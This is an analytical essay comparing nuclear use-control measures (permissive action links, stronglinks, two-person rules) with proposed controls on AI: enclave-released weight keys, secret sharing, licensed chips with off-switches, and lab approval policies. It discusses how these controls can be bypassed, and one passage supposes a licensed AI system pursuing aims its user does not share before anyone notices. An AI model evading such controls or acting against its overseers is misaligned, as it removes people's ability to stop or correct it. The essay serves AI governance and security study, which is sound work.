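A Category D lock accepts several codes, including codes for groups of weapons, so a headquarters can unlock a chosen set with one message and leave the rest of the stockpile locked. A training code makes the weapon respond as it would in war but does not unlock it, so crews can practice without learning the real code.

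The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes two ways to disable a weapon. With command disablement, a person activates a mechanism that ruins critical parts of the warhead. Active protection may detect tampering and damage the parts automatically. Either could stop even a thief with plenty of time, but a false alarm would ruin a good weapon. After some kinds of disablement, the weapon has to go back to the factory for reassembly.

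A lock must also be hard to bypass. The earliest PALs were fairly easy to wire around, so designers buried later ones deep inside the weapon and disguised the switch. In 1961 scientists at the Livermore laboratory began work on a weapon that would become unusable if anyone tampered with its lock, and by 1964 they had shown the approach could work. Newer designs enclose the lock, or the entire weapon, in a protective skin that causes permanent damage when pierced.

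Outsiders cannot determine how well PALs work, because the details are secret and nobody has publicly tested a modern one against a skilled attacker. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported in 1987 that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory was believed unable to detonate one of the newer weapons without the code. In its 1996 manual, the Department of Defense claims only that PALs and similar devices "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts. This may be a more cautious judgment, or it may allow for older locks. Delay is valuable if troops can recover the weapon in time.

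How the later types work is also largely a matter of speculation. One popular theory is that the weapon stores the timing of its detonation sequence in encrypted form and the PAL code is the key that decrypts it, so a thief would have no single switch to bypass. But a lock that accepts several codes, including some for training, must do more than use the entered number directly as a key. Other guesses are that the code turns a set of rotors until scrambled wires connect correctly, or that it moves parts of the weapon into position. Outsiders have also proposed that the violent form of disablement uses a small explosive charge to deform the nuclear core. No official public description confirms any of these ideas.

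### Locks against people and switches against accidents

PALs and the stronglinks inside a warhead are both switches that normally stay open and block the path to detonation. PALs protect against people who want to use a weapon without permission, while stronglinks protect against lightning, fire and crashes.

A stronglink typically closes only after it receives the correct sequence of 24 signals. If each signal randomly took one of two forms, the correct sequence would come up about once in 17 million tries. Modern stronglinks also lock after a single wrong signal. The sequence needs to be unusual, but it does not need to be secret, and the government usually leaves it unclassified. A PAL code, by contrast, would be worthless if everyone knew it, even if an accident such as a lightning strike were unlikely to reproduce it.

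The physicist Sidney Drell, who led a congressional panel on weapon safety in 1990, later wrote that analysis and tests gave confidence in a single stronglink only to better than one in a thousand. To meet the one-in-a-million limit for accidents, designers therefore use two. If the links fail independently, the chance that both fail is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The calculation depends heavily on the two links failing independently. If one accident in 100,000 could defeat both at once, for example through a shared flaw, the combined risk would be about 11 in a million, eleven times the limit. Weapons therefore generally use two links of different construction.

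The same multiplication would be misleading for deliberate misuse. A fire that closes one link does not make the next more likely to close, but a skilled thief who defeats one lock will turn to the other and may use the same knowledge on it.

Stevens reports that Sandia kept safety and use control in separate hardware and separate parts of its organization, partly because their switches should close at different times. A safety switch should close as late as possible, ideally after the crew has irrevocably committed the weapon to its target, so that the protection lasts through most of the flight. The switch in a PAL should close soon after a valid order arrives, so that the crew is ready to act. If one switch did both jobs, unlocking it early would remove protection against accidents while the weapon was still on the ground.

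The two were hard to keep apart in practice with the B61-5 bomb, the first weapon with the improved safety system. The aging F-4 aircraft that carried it in Europe could not send the safety signal in flight. Stevens wanted the ground crew to send the signal when they entered the PAL code, which he believed would happen as late as practicable. The Air Force instead bypassed the safety switch when it loaded the bombs, so its aircraft stood on peacetime alert with one of the bomb's two nuclear safety features out of use.

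### Missing locks and the all-zeros dispute

Locks were installed much more slowly than Wiesner had predicted. Some were in place by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, but reportedly not on the Jupiter missiles in Turkey. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs told the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission.

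In 1974, when fighting broke out between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the secretary of defense learned that many battlefield nuclear weapons still had no PALs and that some of those countries' commanders wanted the weapons. The military took until 1976 to finish installing PALs, about twelve years after Wiesner's date for the widest program. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on simple mechanical combination locks, some of which remained in use in 1987.

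The U.S. Navy largely did without PALs because its weapons at sea were less likely to be captured, no foreign troops had custody of them, and communication with a submerged submarine was slow and unreliable. Navy depth charges and similar weapons used PALs only when ashore. Missile submarines relied on procedures that required several keys and the cooperation of most of the crew. The Navy announced plans in 1997 to add a coded control system to these submarines, and reportedly did so. Yet in 2005 Elliott still thought a crew acting together could, in theory, launch without a code from outside.

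Kennedy's program covered American weapons that British forces would deliver but not Britain's own weapons, and Britain's missile submarines have no permissive action links. The American and British navies both prioritized the "always" requirement at sea, where a lost message could disable a force meant mainly to survive an attack and retaliate.

Bombers and land-based missiles also use coded systems other than PALs. On a B-1 bomber, for example, the crew cannot unlock the PALs from the cockpit, so someone must unlock them before takeoff. The crew then needs another code, for a separate switch, to release the weapons. The Department of Defense also lists a system that requires a code to launch an intercontinental missile.

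Robert McNamara, the defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, ordered locks for the Minuteman, one of these land-based missiles. According to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later studied nuclear command, the Strategic Air Command set every code to 00000000 so that the locks would not slow a launch. Blair said the locks came into real use only in 1977. The Air Force denies that it ever used eight zeros as the code.

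The public evidence does not settle the matter. Elliott repeats Blair's claim but notes that an eight-digit code fits none of the known PAL categories. That is weak evidence against the claim, because the Minuteman lock may have been a different kind of launch control. Elliott also mistakenly puts the activation of the locks nearly 20 years after their installation, although McNamara took office only 16 years before 1977. Many retellings of the story go back to Blair, so their number adds little support.

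If Blair was right, civilian leaders believed they had a safeguard that its operators had made useless without telling them. This would be a clear case of Feaver's paradox of control, in which people who find a restriction unworkable invent a shortcut. A launch still required the cooperation of several people, so no officer could have launched a missile alone. But an inspector who checked only that the locks were installed would not have discovered the problem.

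## Locks for AI models and chips

A permissive action link (PAL) is useful because it is built into the weapon and hard to bypass, someone other than the crew holds its code, and some types can ruin a captured weapon. Engineers can build a similar lock for AI by encrypting a model's weights so that only approved machines can read them, or by designing chips that stop working without a current authorization. Companies already sell equipment for locking weights, but chips that need authorization are still mostly designs.

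### Releasing the key only to verified hardware

Encryption protects the weights only until a computer decrypts them to run the model. Cryptographers have ways of computing on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes these methods as too immature for models of this size. The aim is therefore to decrypt the weights only where nobody can see them.

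That place is an enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment. It is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off, so that not even the machine's own operating system can read its memory. An enclave can also produce an attestation, a signed record of exactly which program it has loaded. The signature depends on a secret key inside the hardware, so an ordinary computer cannot fake it unless that key leaks. The weights then reach the enclave as follows:

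1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted file in ordinary storage. A separate key server keeps the decryption key.
2. The data center starts an approved program inside an enclave. The enclave generates a temporary pair of keys: a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message to it, and a private key that never leaves it.
3. The enclave sends the key server its attestation, which includes the public key.
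4. The server checks the signature and confirms that the program is on its approved list.
5. If both checks succeed, the server encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it. An eavesdropper cannot read it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights in its sealed memory and runs the model. After a restart, it has to pass the same checks again.

Because the server checks the program as well as the machine, the owner can allow some uses of the weights without allowing all of them. The owner could release the key to a program that only answers questions, and refuse it to one that retrains the model or writes the weights to a disk. A PAL cannot distinguish between uses in this way. But the program then needs as much protection as the key. If only one party compiles it, the others cannot be sure that it contains no hidden leak. To check, each party could compile the same source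 code and compare the results.

The owner also has to decide where to put the key server. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who takes over the administrator's account can edit the access rules and give himself the right to decrypt. The encryption would still be switched on, so an inspector who checked only that would notice nothing, as with a PAL set to all zeros. A server on the owner's premises avoids this danger but is hard to build securely. The server can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it.

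RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out what the strictest protection would need. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, one co-author's security firm, the report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack weights and defines five levels of security. The top two levels are for models dangerous enough that state-backed groups, or the most capable states themselves, might try to steal them. At those levels, Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain, the enclave must resist physical attack, run only audited and signed code, and generate and keep the key itself.

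They add that for such models the owner might keep the weights inside enclaves from the start of training, so that its own staff never have a readable copy. This would partly meet Forethought's demand for security against senior executives, provided no executive could change the list of approved programs alone.

### Splitting a key among several people

Secret sharing divides a key among several holders so that none of them can use it alone. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. A small example of the method uses arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17, so 17 becomes 0 and 25 becomes 8.

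Suppose the secret is 5. The person who sets up the scheme picks a random slope, here 3, and draws the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x.

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. The three holders receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of them can reconstruct the line. For example, the first and third holders' heights differ by 6 over two steps, so the slope is 3 and the secret is 8 − 3 = 5.

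One holder alone learns nothing about the secret. A share of 8 fits a secret of 5 with a slope of 3, a secret of 0 with a slope of 8, or a secret of 10 with a slope of 15. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and since the slope was random, all 17 remain equally likely. This depends on using remainders, because in ordinary arithmetic a holder who knew that the slope was positive would know the secret was below 8.

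Real systems use very large numbers instead of 17. A curve with more bends can require three or more shares, which gives k-of-n authorization for any k and n.

Using shares is better than cutting a code in half, as the custodians of early PALs could do. Someone with two digits of a four-digit code has only 100 possibilities left to try, and losing either half means losing the code. A thief who has one share gains nothing from it, and the scheme still works if any one of the three shares is lost.

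The key is most vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because the machine that combines them then has the whole key and could keep it. The holders can combine the shares inside an enclave. If the key is used to sign approvals, each holder can instead sign separately, and the chip or server can require a minimum number of signatures, so the complete key never exists in one place.

### Chips that stop without a current license

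Locking a model's weights protects only that model, but a lock on the chip would apply to any model the chip runs, including one stolen in readable form.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across every AI chip. Each block does a simple but essential job, such as routing data, only while it has an allowance. When the chip powers on, the allowance is zero. The block generates a long random number and sends it to an authorizer, probably through the chip's owner. The authorizer approves by signing a license for that number with a private key. The block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the chip, then adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation uses one unit, and when none is left the block stops working, which spoils the chip's calculations.

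The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old license, whereas anyone who learns a PAL code can use it until someone changes it. Petrie also makes the chip stop by default, so the authorizer never has to send a shutdown command, which a thief could block by shielding the chip.

The blocks would take up little room. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The main defense is the number of blocks, because an intruder would have to defeat most of them on each chip without damaging the circuits beside them, while finding a single flaw is normally enough.

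That reasoning works best against someone who tampers with the blocks one by one. A design mistake would be present in every copy, just as two identical stronglinks could share a flaw. Petrie therefore suggests using several kinds of block that rely on different cryptography. His goal is to stop a secret project with perhaps a billion dollars from using 10,000 or more chips without authorization, though a skilled laboratory might still unlock a few. He treats a government with physical access to the chips as a harder case.

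Other designs would slow the chip down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a RAND scheme in which a chip drops to 1 percent of its normal performance when its license expires. A data center with 100,000 such chips could still do the work of 1,000. That would help a lawful owner through an interruption, but it would also leave a thief with useful computing power.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) argue for finer control than a full shutdown. They object that a shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip and is too blunt when nobody is sure whether an AI system is dangerous. They simulated restrictions on an Nvidia chip's fast internal memory, and cutting one resource to an eighth reduced performance by up to 80 percent. Their method does not address how to detect that a model has become dangerous,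 and a slower AGI might still do serious harm.

### What exists in December 2026

Locks on model weights are the most developed. Microsoft's Azure cloud service already runs language models inside enclaves and publishes which models and programs it has approved, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

Enclaves also now slow AI chips only slightly, at least when running models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with and without enclave protection, using up to eight Nvidia B200 chips. For running models, a well-configured system lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed, though standard software could lose 30 to 40 percent. Training lost 10 to 13 percent, because the chips exchange a great deal of data and must encrypt it. Two months earlier, Ansari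 had written that enclaves on AI chips did not yet work across several chips. The tests show that this is at least partly out of date, but they covered only one machine, and the largest training runs use thousands of chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they did not test whether the protection works.

Specialists think these locks still need work. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts what would most improve AI security. Enclaves for weights and other sensitive parts ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights ranked eighth. Such a module would be the closest AI equivalent of the protective skin around a modern PAL.

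The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes an early demonstration, made with the startup Mithril Security, that came even closer to the PAL's original purpose. A borrower could run a model on its own machines but could not take the weights, and the lender kept an off-switch that the borrower could not remove. The institute and Mithril imagined the United States leasing advanced models to its allies this way, much as it had placed locked bombs on allied airfields. The demonstration ran on ordinary processors and was not ready for real use.

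Chip licensing is much less advanced. Ansari considers built-in off-switches plausible but notes that they lack a working prototype. Requiring several parties to approve a training run, which he compares to the nuclear two-person rule, is only a concept. He cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers began in January 2027, the controls would become widespread in mid-2032 at the earliest. Until then, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out, much of the world's computing power would be in older chips that lack these controls.

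Congress is close to requiring a weaker measure, the Chip Security Act, which would make chipmakers track where advanced AI chips are and report suspected smuggling, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the act's supporters won the last approval they needed to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress still had to pass.

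One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a server at a known place that sends the chip a signal and waits for an answer only that chip can give. Light travels about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Nvidia has a tracking tool that covers more than 100,000 chips, and in late November the company said it would require some foreign cloud companies to use it (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*).

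Tracking shows that a chip is somewhere it shouldn't be but does not stop it from working. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters in 2025 that he also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up. The Chip Security Act does not do this. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster will propose a license check for every advanced chip in 2027.

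### How the locks compare with a PAL

| Property | PAL | Encrypted weights | Licensed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | Yes, deep inside the weapon in later types | Only while the weights are encrypted; a readable copy has no lock | Yes in new chips, if makers agree; older chips have none |
| Hard to bypass | Probably, for newer types | As hard as breaking into the enclave | By design, but nobody has built one to attack |
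| Code held elsewhere | Yes | Yes, if the machine's operator does not control the key server | Yes, the authorizer keeps the signing key |
| Able to disable | Some types can ruin the weapon | The owner can refuse the next key release but cannot reach a readable copy | The chip stops when its allowance runs out |
| Able to lock again | Yes, if troops or a remote command can reach it | After a restart, if no readable copy has escaped | Automatically |

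The most serious difference between encrypted weights and a bomb locked with a permissive action link (PAL) is that the weights can be copied. A bomb thief has to defeat the lock on every weapon he wants to use, but a thief who obtains one readable copy of the weights can make as many unlocked copies as he likes. Licensed chips would reduce this danger if the thief had no other chips to run the copies on.

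Model weights described as "encrypted" can still exist in readable form. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that Nvidia's design leaves them unencrypted in the AI chip's memory and restricts who can read them, because encrypting that memory would slow every calculation too much. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's general description of such chips is consistent with this, though Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted even in the chip's memory. Backups and copies left over from training may have no protection at all.

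Enclaves also have a mixed record. Ansari notes that researchers repeatedly broke Intel's earlier SGX enclaves by inferring secrets from side effects of the computation or by inducing faults in the processor. He thinks a realistic standard for these controls is that they reveal tampering, as in nuclear inspections. Such evidence is useful to an inspector, who can act on it later, but it comes too late for a custodian of weights.

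A thief also might not need the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) observes that someone can pass some of the know-how behind a model to a rival in a short conversation, which no lock on a file would prevent.

### Permission to run and permission to ask

Both kinds of lock check whether a machine may run a model, but not what the user intends to do with it. Hurel and colleagues treat model theft, stolen login details and tricks that get around a model's safeguards as separate risks. Encrypted weights mainly address model theft. An intruder with an official's password, or an official intent on misuse, would still reach a licensed model on verified hardware.

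Petrie suggests that future licenses might permit only certain weights or approved kinds of work. This could stop an unauthorized retraining run, because retraining is a distinct type of computation. It would be much less useful against a harmful question that looks like a harmless one, so *Resourced Authority* (2026) leaves it to people and institutions outside the chip to judge harm.

Ma and Forzani point out that licensing also assumes that the threat is an unauthorized human user, so it fails when a licensed AI system pursues aims its user does not share. An authorizer could refuse to renew the license, but only after someone noticed the problem, and the system could do a great deal before its allowance ran out.

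### Lost keys and broken connections

Lemnitzer's worry about losing a headquarters that held the codes would also apply to chip licensing, even in peacetime. A PAL needs its code only when war seems close, but Petrie's chips might need new licenses every day. Such frequent use would reveal many faults before a crisis, but a failed license server could stop work at hospitals or ministries.

Petrie considers three such failures. If someone destroyed every copy of the signing key, the chips would be useless forever, so he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Each backup could also be stolen, but secret sharing eases the tradeoff between losing the key and exposing it to theft. If three holders each have an independent 5 percent chance of losing their share, and recovering the key takes any two of the three shares, the chance of losing the key is about 0.7 percent. An attacker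 might also steal the signing key and issue unlimited licenses, so Petrie suggests requiring several signatures and using different keys for different batches of chips. Finally, an attacker might cut the chips' connection to the authorizer. Licenses that last for days would allow time for repairs, and in an emergency couriers could carry licenses on storage devices.

Longer licenses would also let a stolen chip keep working for longer, and they give less protection in a war than they seem to. The allowance returns to zero whenever a chip loses power, so an enemy who cut both the electricity and the connection to the authorizer could leave an undamaged data center locked when the power came back.

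Under Petrie's design, a government cannot store emergency licenses at a site the way it can give a custodian a PAL code in advance, because each license is issued in response to a random number that the chip has just generated. The site would instead need its own signing key. Whoever held that key could run the chips indefinitely without asking anyone, so the government would be delegating far more than one use. Giving each site a key that worked only on its own chips would limit the damage from misuse.

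Encrypted weights raise a milder version of the problem, because a model that is already running does not need the key server again until it restarts. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the server offline except when an enclave needs the key. This protects against theft but slows recovery after an attack, when many machines may have to restart at once.

### Who gains power from the keys

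In *Resourced Authority*, authority over licensed chips rests with whoever controls the key that signs their licenses. In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Lutnick needed Anthropic to comply in order to shut down its models. An official who controlled a signing key could let the licenses expire, whether or not the company agreed. He could do the same to a rival agency or a court that relied on licensed chips, and gain exclusive access to AGI by cutting off everyone else's.

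TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether even its location feature could be a back door, which the company denies. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that chip controls could weaken foreign trust in American technology if the government introduces them too early. A remote off-switch would alarm foreign buyers far more than a location check, and Ansari expects many states to reject one controlled by a single government.

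Several holders could share the signing key, but that would affect who can block the chips as well as who can run them. If all three of three holders had to sign, any one of them could stop the chips by refusing. If any two were enough, one holder alone could neither run nor stop them. Nobody has worked out in practice how to choose the holders or what should happen when one does not respond.

The chipmaker also has power over these locks. Enclaves rely on secret keys that the manufacturer puts into its chips, and anyone who copied those keys could make a false enclave look genuine to the key server. With Petrie's blocks, anyone who added an extra public key to the design could unlock every chip made from it. Petrie recommends taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips to look for such changes. A government that relied on either lock would need its own inspectors at the factory,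 or would have to trust the manufacturer with a good deal of control over its AGI.

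## Two-person rules for weapons crews and for AI staff

Secret sharing can keep one person from using a key alone, but people still have to load the codes, repair the equipment and guard it. The U.S. Air Force applies its "two-person concept" to this work, under which no one may be alone with a nuclear weapon or the equipment that controls one.

### What the second person is for

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) applies the two-person rule to every weapon and every "critical component". A component is critical if bypassing, activating or tampering with it could contribute to an unauthorized or accidental launch, or could send a weapon to the wrong target. A missile's guidance set can qualify even while it is in temporary storage overnight without its codes. Any area that contains a weapon or a critical component is a "no-lone zone".

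A commander has to authorize each member of a two-person team, and a supervisor has to confirm that each is qualified. Both members must be assigned to the task, be trained in nuclear safety and control, and know how those requirements apply to it. They must also pass a reliability screening that continues for as long as they work with the weapons. Most importantly, each must be able to promptly detect a wrong or unauthorized step. A cook watching a technician rewire a launch panel, for example, could not tell whether a step was wrong or unauthorized, and so could not help prevent one.

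The two-person rule forbids leaving anyone alone with the opportunity to tamper, which the Air Force defines as enough time and physical closeness to do damage. A team member may enter a lavatory inside a no-lone zone alone if the lavatory gives no access to anything critical and the others know where he is. If he is alone beside an open panel for long enough to damage it, his colleagues must report a violation even if he touched nothing.

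Two people who both have only interim certification cannot form a two-person team, and the guard at the entrance cannot act as the second person for someone inside. An unqualified visitor working in the zone needs two escorts, and they too must be able to recognize a wrong step.

When no team is present, the U.S. Air Force can keep critical components behind two padlocks that no single person can open, with alarms monitored at a staffed post elsewhere. It can also use seals that show tampering. Its *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires a two-person team to inspect the seals on the launch panels and related equipment at every crew change, and at least once every 24 hours.

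No individual, courier team or installation team may have a combination of codes that reveals all the information needed to enable or launch a weapon, so two corrupt couriers would still lack some of that information. The Air Force also keeps the number of people at each operation as low as the work allows.

### From the order to the key turns

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of an American response to a Russian missile attack. The launch order to the crews is about half the length of a tweet. It contains the chosen war plan, the launch time, and codes to unlock the missiles and prove the message is genuine. In this timeline, the land-based missile crews have about two minutes to check the message, aim and unlock their missiles, and send the launch signals.

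Each launch control center has two officers on duty. One of them may sleep, but not after they have unlocked the container that holds the codes for checking orders, and normally not while a visitor is present. One may sleep during a visit by certain of the crew's own commanders, provided that the commander is the only visitor, has passed the reliability screening, does not know the current unlock codes, and has never had access to studies of how an unauthorized launch might happen. The Air Force therefore treats even a senior officer as a possible threat if he has such knowledge.

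Both officers must authenticate the order before they send any command. They then enable the missiles. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* quotes an officer who compares this step to cocking a pistol. To launch the missiles, the officers turn a key and three other switches at the same time.

On the older Minuteman II, the two officers each had a key, and the key switches were 12 feet apart so that one person could not turn both, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes the procedure at Delta One, a former launch center. The officers took the keys from a small red safe and strapped themselves into their chairs. The commander then called out the codes one character at a time, and the deputy checked and repeated each one before they turned the keys.

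When a two-officer crew turns its keys, it sends only a vote to launch. The crew can send that vote to any number of the squadron's missiles, but a launch takes two different votes, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *Mighty Ninety demonstrates weapon system reliability*. The second vote comes from another launch center or from an airborne command post. If both votes come from the ground, a launch requires four officers in two separate places.

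Other crews can also vote against a launch. At least two centers must normally be able to monitor each missile and inhibit its launch, and a crew that sees signs of an unauthorized command must begin inhibiting the launch immediately. If one center could launch a missile and no other could stop it, the Air Force has to lock that missile in a safe position. Wiese reports that several centers together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch, so a crew cannot block a valid order by itself either.

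The U.S. Air Force sets a "one-vote timer" to at least 30 minutes so that other centers have time to notice a single launch command and stop it. A lone vote presumably takes effect when the timer runs out, since the delay would otherwise make little sense, although this is not in the rules. An officer told Wiese that "one crew can't launch by themselves", but that may be true only while another center is able to object. If an attack had destroyed every other center, the last surviving crew could apparently still carry out the president's order once the timer ran out. The same rule would then favor the never side of the dilemma in peacetime and the always side after such an attack.

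The Air Force has more explicit rules for planned exceptions. When only one center can monitor and inhibit the missiles in peacetime, its launch panel holds only the code for stopping a launch. If tension rises, commanders can allow a panel with real launch codes, but two full crews must serve in the center together, and both must authenticate an order. This arrangement still requires four officers, but it puts them in one room, where they can more easily influence one another.

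### How many people should have to agree

Launch votes are a form of k-of-n authorization, in which at least k of n people must approve. Suppose that each person is available for a valid order 95 percent of the time, and that there is a 1 percent chance that any one of them would help to misuse the system. If they act independently, the chance that at least two of three are available is

3 × 0.95² × 0.05 + 0.95³ ≈ 0.993.

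The first term covers the three ways exactly two people can be available, and the second covers all three being available. Replacing 0.95 with 0.01 and 0.05 with 0.99 gives the chance that enough of them would join in misuse. The last column below adds a 0.1 percent chance that one superior could sway everyone.

| Rule | Enough people available | Misuse, if all act independently | Misuse, if one superior might sway everyone |
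|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One person alone | 95% | 1% | 1.1% |
| Two of two | 90.25% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Two of three | 99.3% | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| Three of five | 99.9% | 0.001% | 0.10% |

Without the superior, the table seems to show a way out of the always/never dilemma. Requiring two people instead of one makes misuse a hundred times less likely but loses almost one valid order in ten. Adding a spare third person recovers most of those orders, but also gives a plotter another possible accomplice, so the chance of misuse triples. Requiring three of five people reduces both misuse and lost orders compared with two of two, but it takes a larger staff and, in an emergency, time to reach three people.

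Most of this gain disappears if there is a 0.1 percent chance that one superior controls all the approvers. The risk of misuse under a three-of-five rule then rises from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, which makes the rule hardly safer than two of two. Adding approvers would not help, because the risk cannot fall below that 0.1 percent. It would help to replace some of them with people the same superior cannot promote, dismiss or threaten, such as staff of another agency or of Congress.

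Availability has the same weakness. If there were a 1 percent chance that a communications failure would cut off all five people at once, the chance that at least three were available would fall from 99.9 to 98.9 percent. A shared source of information can also mislead everyone at once. Blair knows of an exercise in which Strategic Command, the headquarters for American nuclear forces, mistakenly retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one. If a mistaken order carried valid codes, every crew would find it genuine, so requiring ten crews to agree would not catch the error.

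The arithmetic also assumes that an honest person always notices misuse. Suppose one person proposes an action and the other approves half of all proposals without understanding them. A dishonest proposer would succeed about half the time, and the risk would be 0.5 percent, fifty times the figure in the table. Requiring each person to be able to detect a wrong step, as the Air Force does, therefore reduces risk more than adding a third or fourth signature from someone who cannot.

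The Air Force deliberately assigns some checks to people who did not do the work being checked. Before certain electronic launch tests, a two-person team that had no part in preparing the missile site makes a "last-look inspection". An organization separate from the developers checks some nuclear weapon software for functions that should not be there, especially malicious ones.

The 95 and 1 percent figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to find. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, the military measures the probability that crews will receive a valid order and take every step to carry it out, but it does not combine this with the reliability of the weapons, so the overall chance that an order would succeed is unknown. Nobody can measure an officer's willingness to misuse a weapon in the same way, because almost no officer has had the chance.

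### What AI developers say they require

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the research organization METR, found that 11 of 12 published company policies, all but the Korean firm Naver's, covered the security of model weights. A general promise to protect weights does not show whether one employee can access them alone.

In May 2025, Anthropic placed a new model, Claude Opus 4, under a stricter security standard. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists two-party authorization among the main measures. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said that this covered access to model weights and was one of more than 100 security controls. Another control limits how fast data can leave the secure network. Because weights are very large files, the limit gives security staff time to notice a theft, much as the one-vote timer gives other missile crews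 time to object.

The standard had a significant gap. Under its policy at the time, Anthropic did not promise that its defenses as a whole would stop "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as people who had access to the systems that process the weights or could request it. Two-person rules are mainly meant to stop such people, and a two-party rule should still make theft harder for them.

Anthropic refers to stronger "change management" for changes to training. The phrase usually means that engineers record and review a change before it takes effect, which need not involve two people approving each new training run. Anthropic also grants wider permissions by exempting some customers from its automatic blocks on dangerous requests, after checking that the organization is legitimate, has basic security and has followed the usage policy. These checks apply to the customer and don't specify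 how many Anthropic employees must approve an exemption, which is what matters if an employee is misusing the system.

OpenAI published three accounts of its safeguards in August and September 2026, as it prepared its model Astra for release. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) promises stronger protection and encryption for weights, tighter limits on networks and tools, and more monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company is reducing "standing privileges", the permissions that staff or software hold all the time. This resembles the Air Force's concern with opportunity, since an engineer who can copy the weights whenever he likes poses a risk even before he does anything wrong. Neither account mentions a two-person rule, nor does the third, *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI may still have such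 a rule, since companies have good reasons not to publish every detail of their security.

These are all companies' descriptions of themselves, and a two-party rule that looks sound on paper can fail in practice. One engineer might control two accounts, or a busy colleague might approve every request within seconds. An auditor could look for both faults in the approval records, and could ask an employee to try, alone, to copy a harmless test file from the same storage. The auditor should also check whether one manager supervises both approvers and whether anyone can change the list of approvers without a second person. California's SB 53 adds some legal pressure, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The outside auditors promised under the White House Accord may add little, because they will mainly check how models behave, not who can access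 them.

The Air Force's instructions are stated policy too, and the dispute over the Minuteman codes is a reminder that crews may not follow such rules. But the Air Force has more ways to detect violations. Staff must report them, commands inspect their units, and a unit must earn a "Ready" rating in an inspection before it takes on nuclear work. The Air Force also cannot loosen the missile safety rules on its own, because the secretary of defense has authority over them. Anthropic, by contrast, reserved the right to change its measures as it learned more, and to switch them off if Claude Opus 4 turned out not to need them. That is reasonable for a company that is still experimenting, but a government could not rely on a safeguard if the people it restrains can remove it.

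### Millions of routine instructions

Joint approval of every act would be impractical for an AGI in constant use. If the AGI received 100 million instructions a day and two people each spent 30 seconds reviewing every one, the government would need about 208,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day. The government would have to reserve joint approval for rare and serious acts, such as copying the AGI's weights.

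For routine work, officials could approve a whole class of acts once. The Air Force already does this alongside its two-person rule by limiting technicians to certified procedures and equipment and requiring them to follow exactly the written steps that protect a weapon's safety features. Three officials from different agencies could likewise agree to let the tax authority use an AGI to draft letters, without giving the AGI access to the internet or to payments, and software could enforce those limits. Anthropic's exemptions for vetted customers are similar, but are based on the kind of user.

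A class must be narrow to work as a safeguard. The official who wants to stay in office illegally could request a study of emergency powers under a class called "legal research" and speeches under another. Classes also tend to grow as users ask for more tools or databases, so each extension should need the same joint approval as the original class, and each class should expire unless the approvers renew it.

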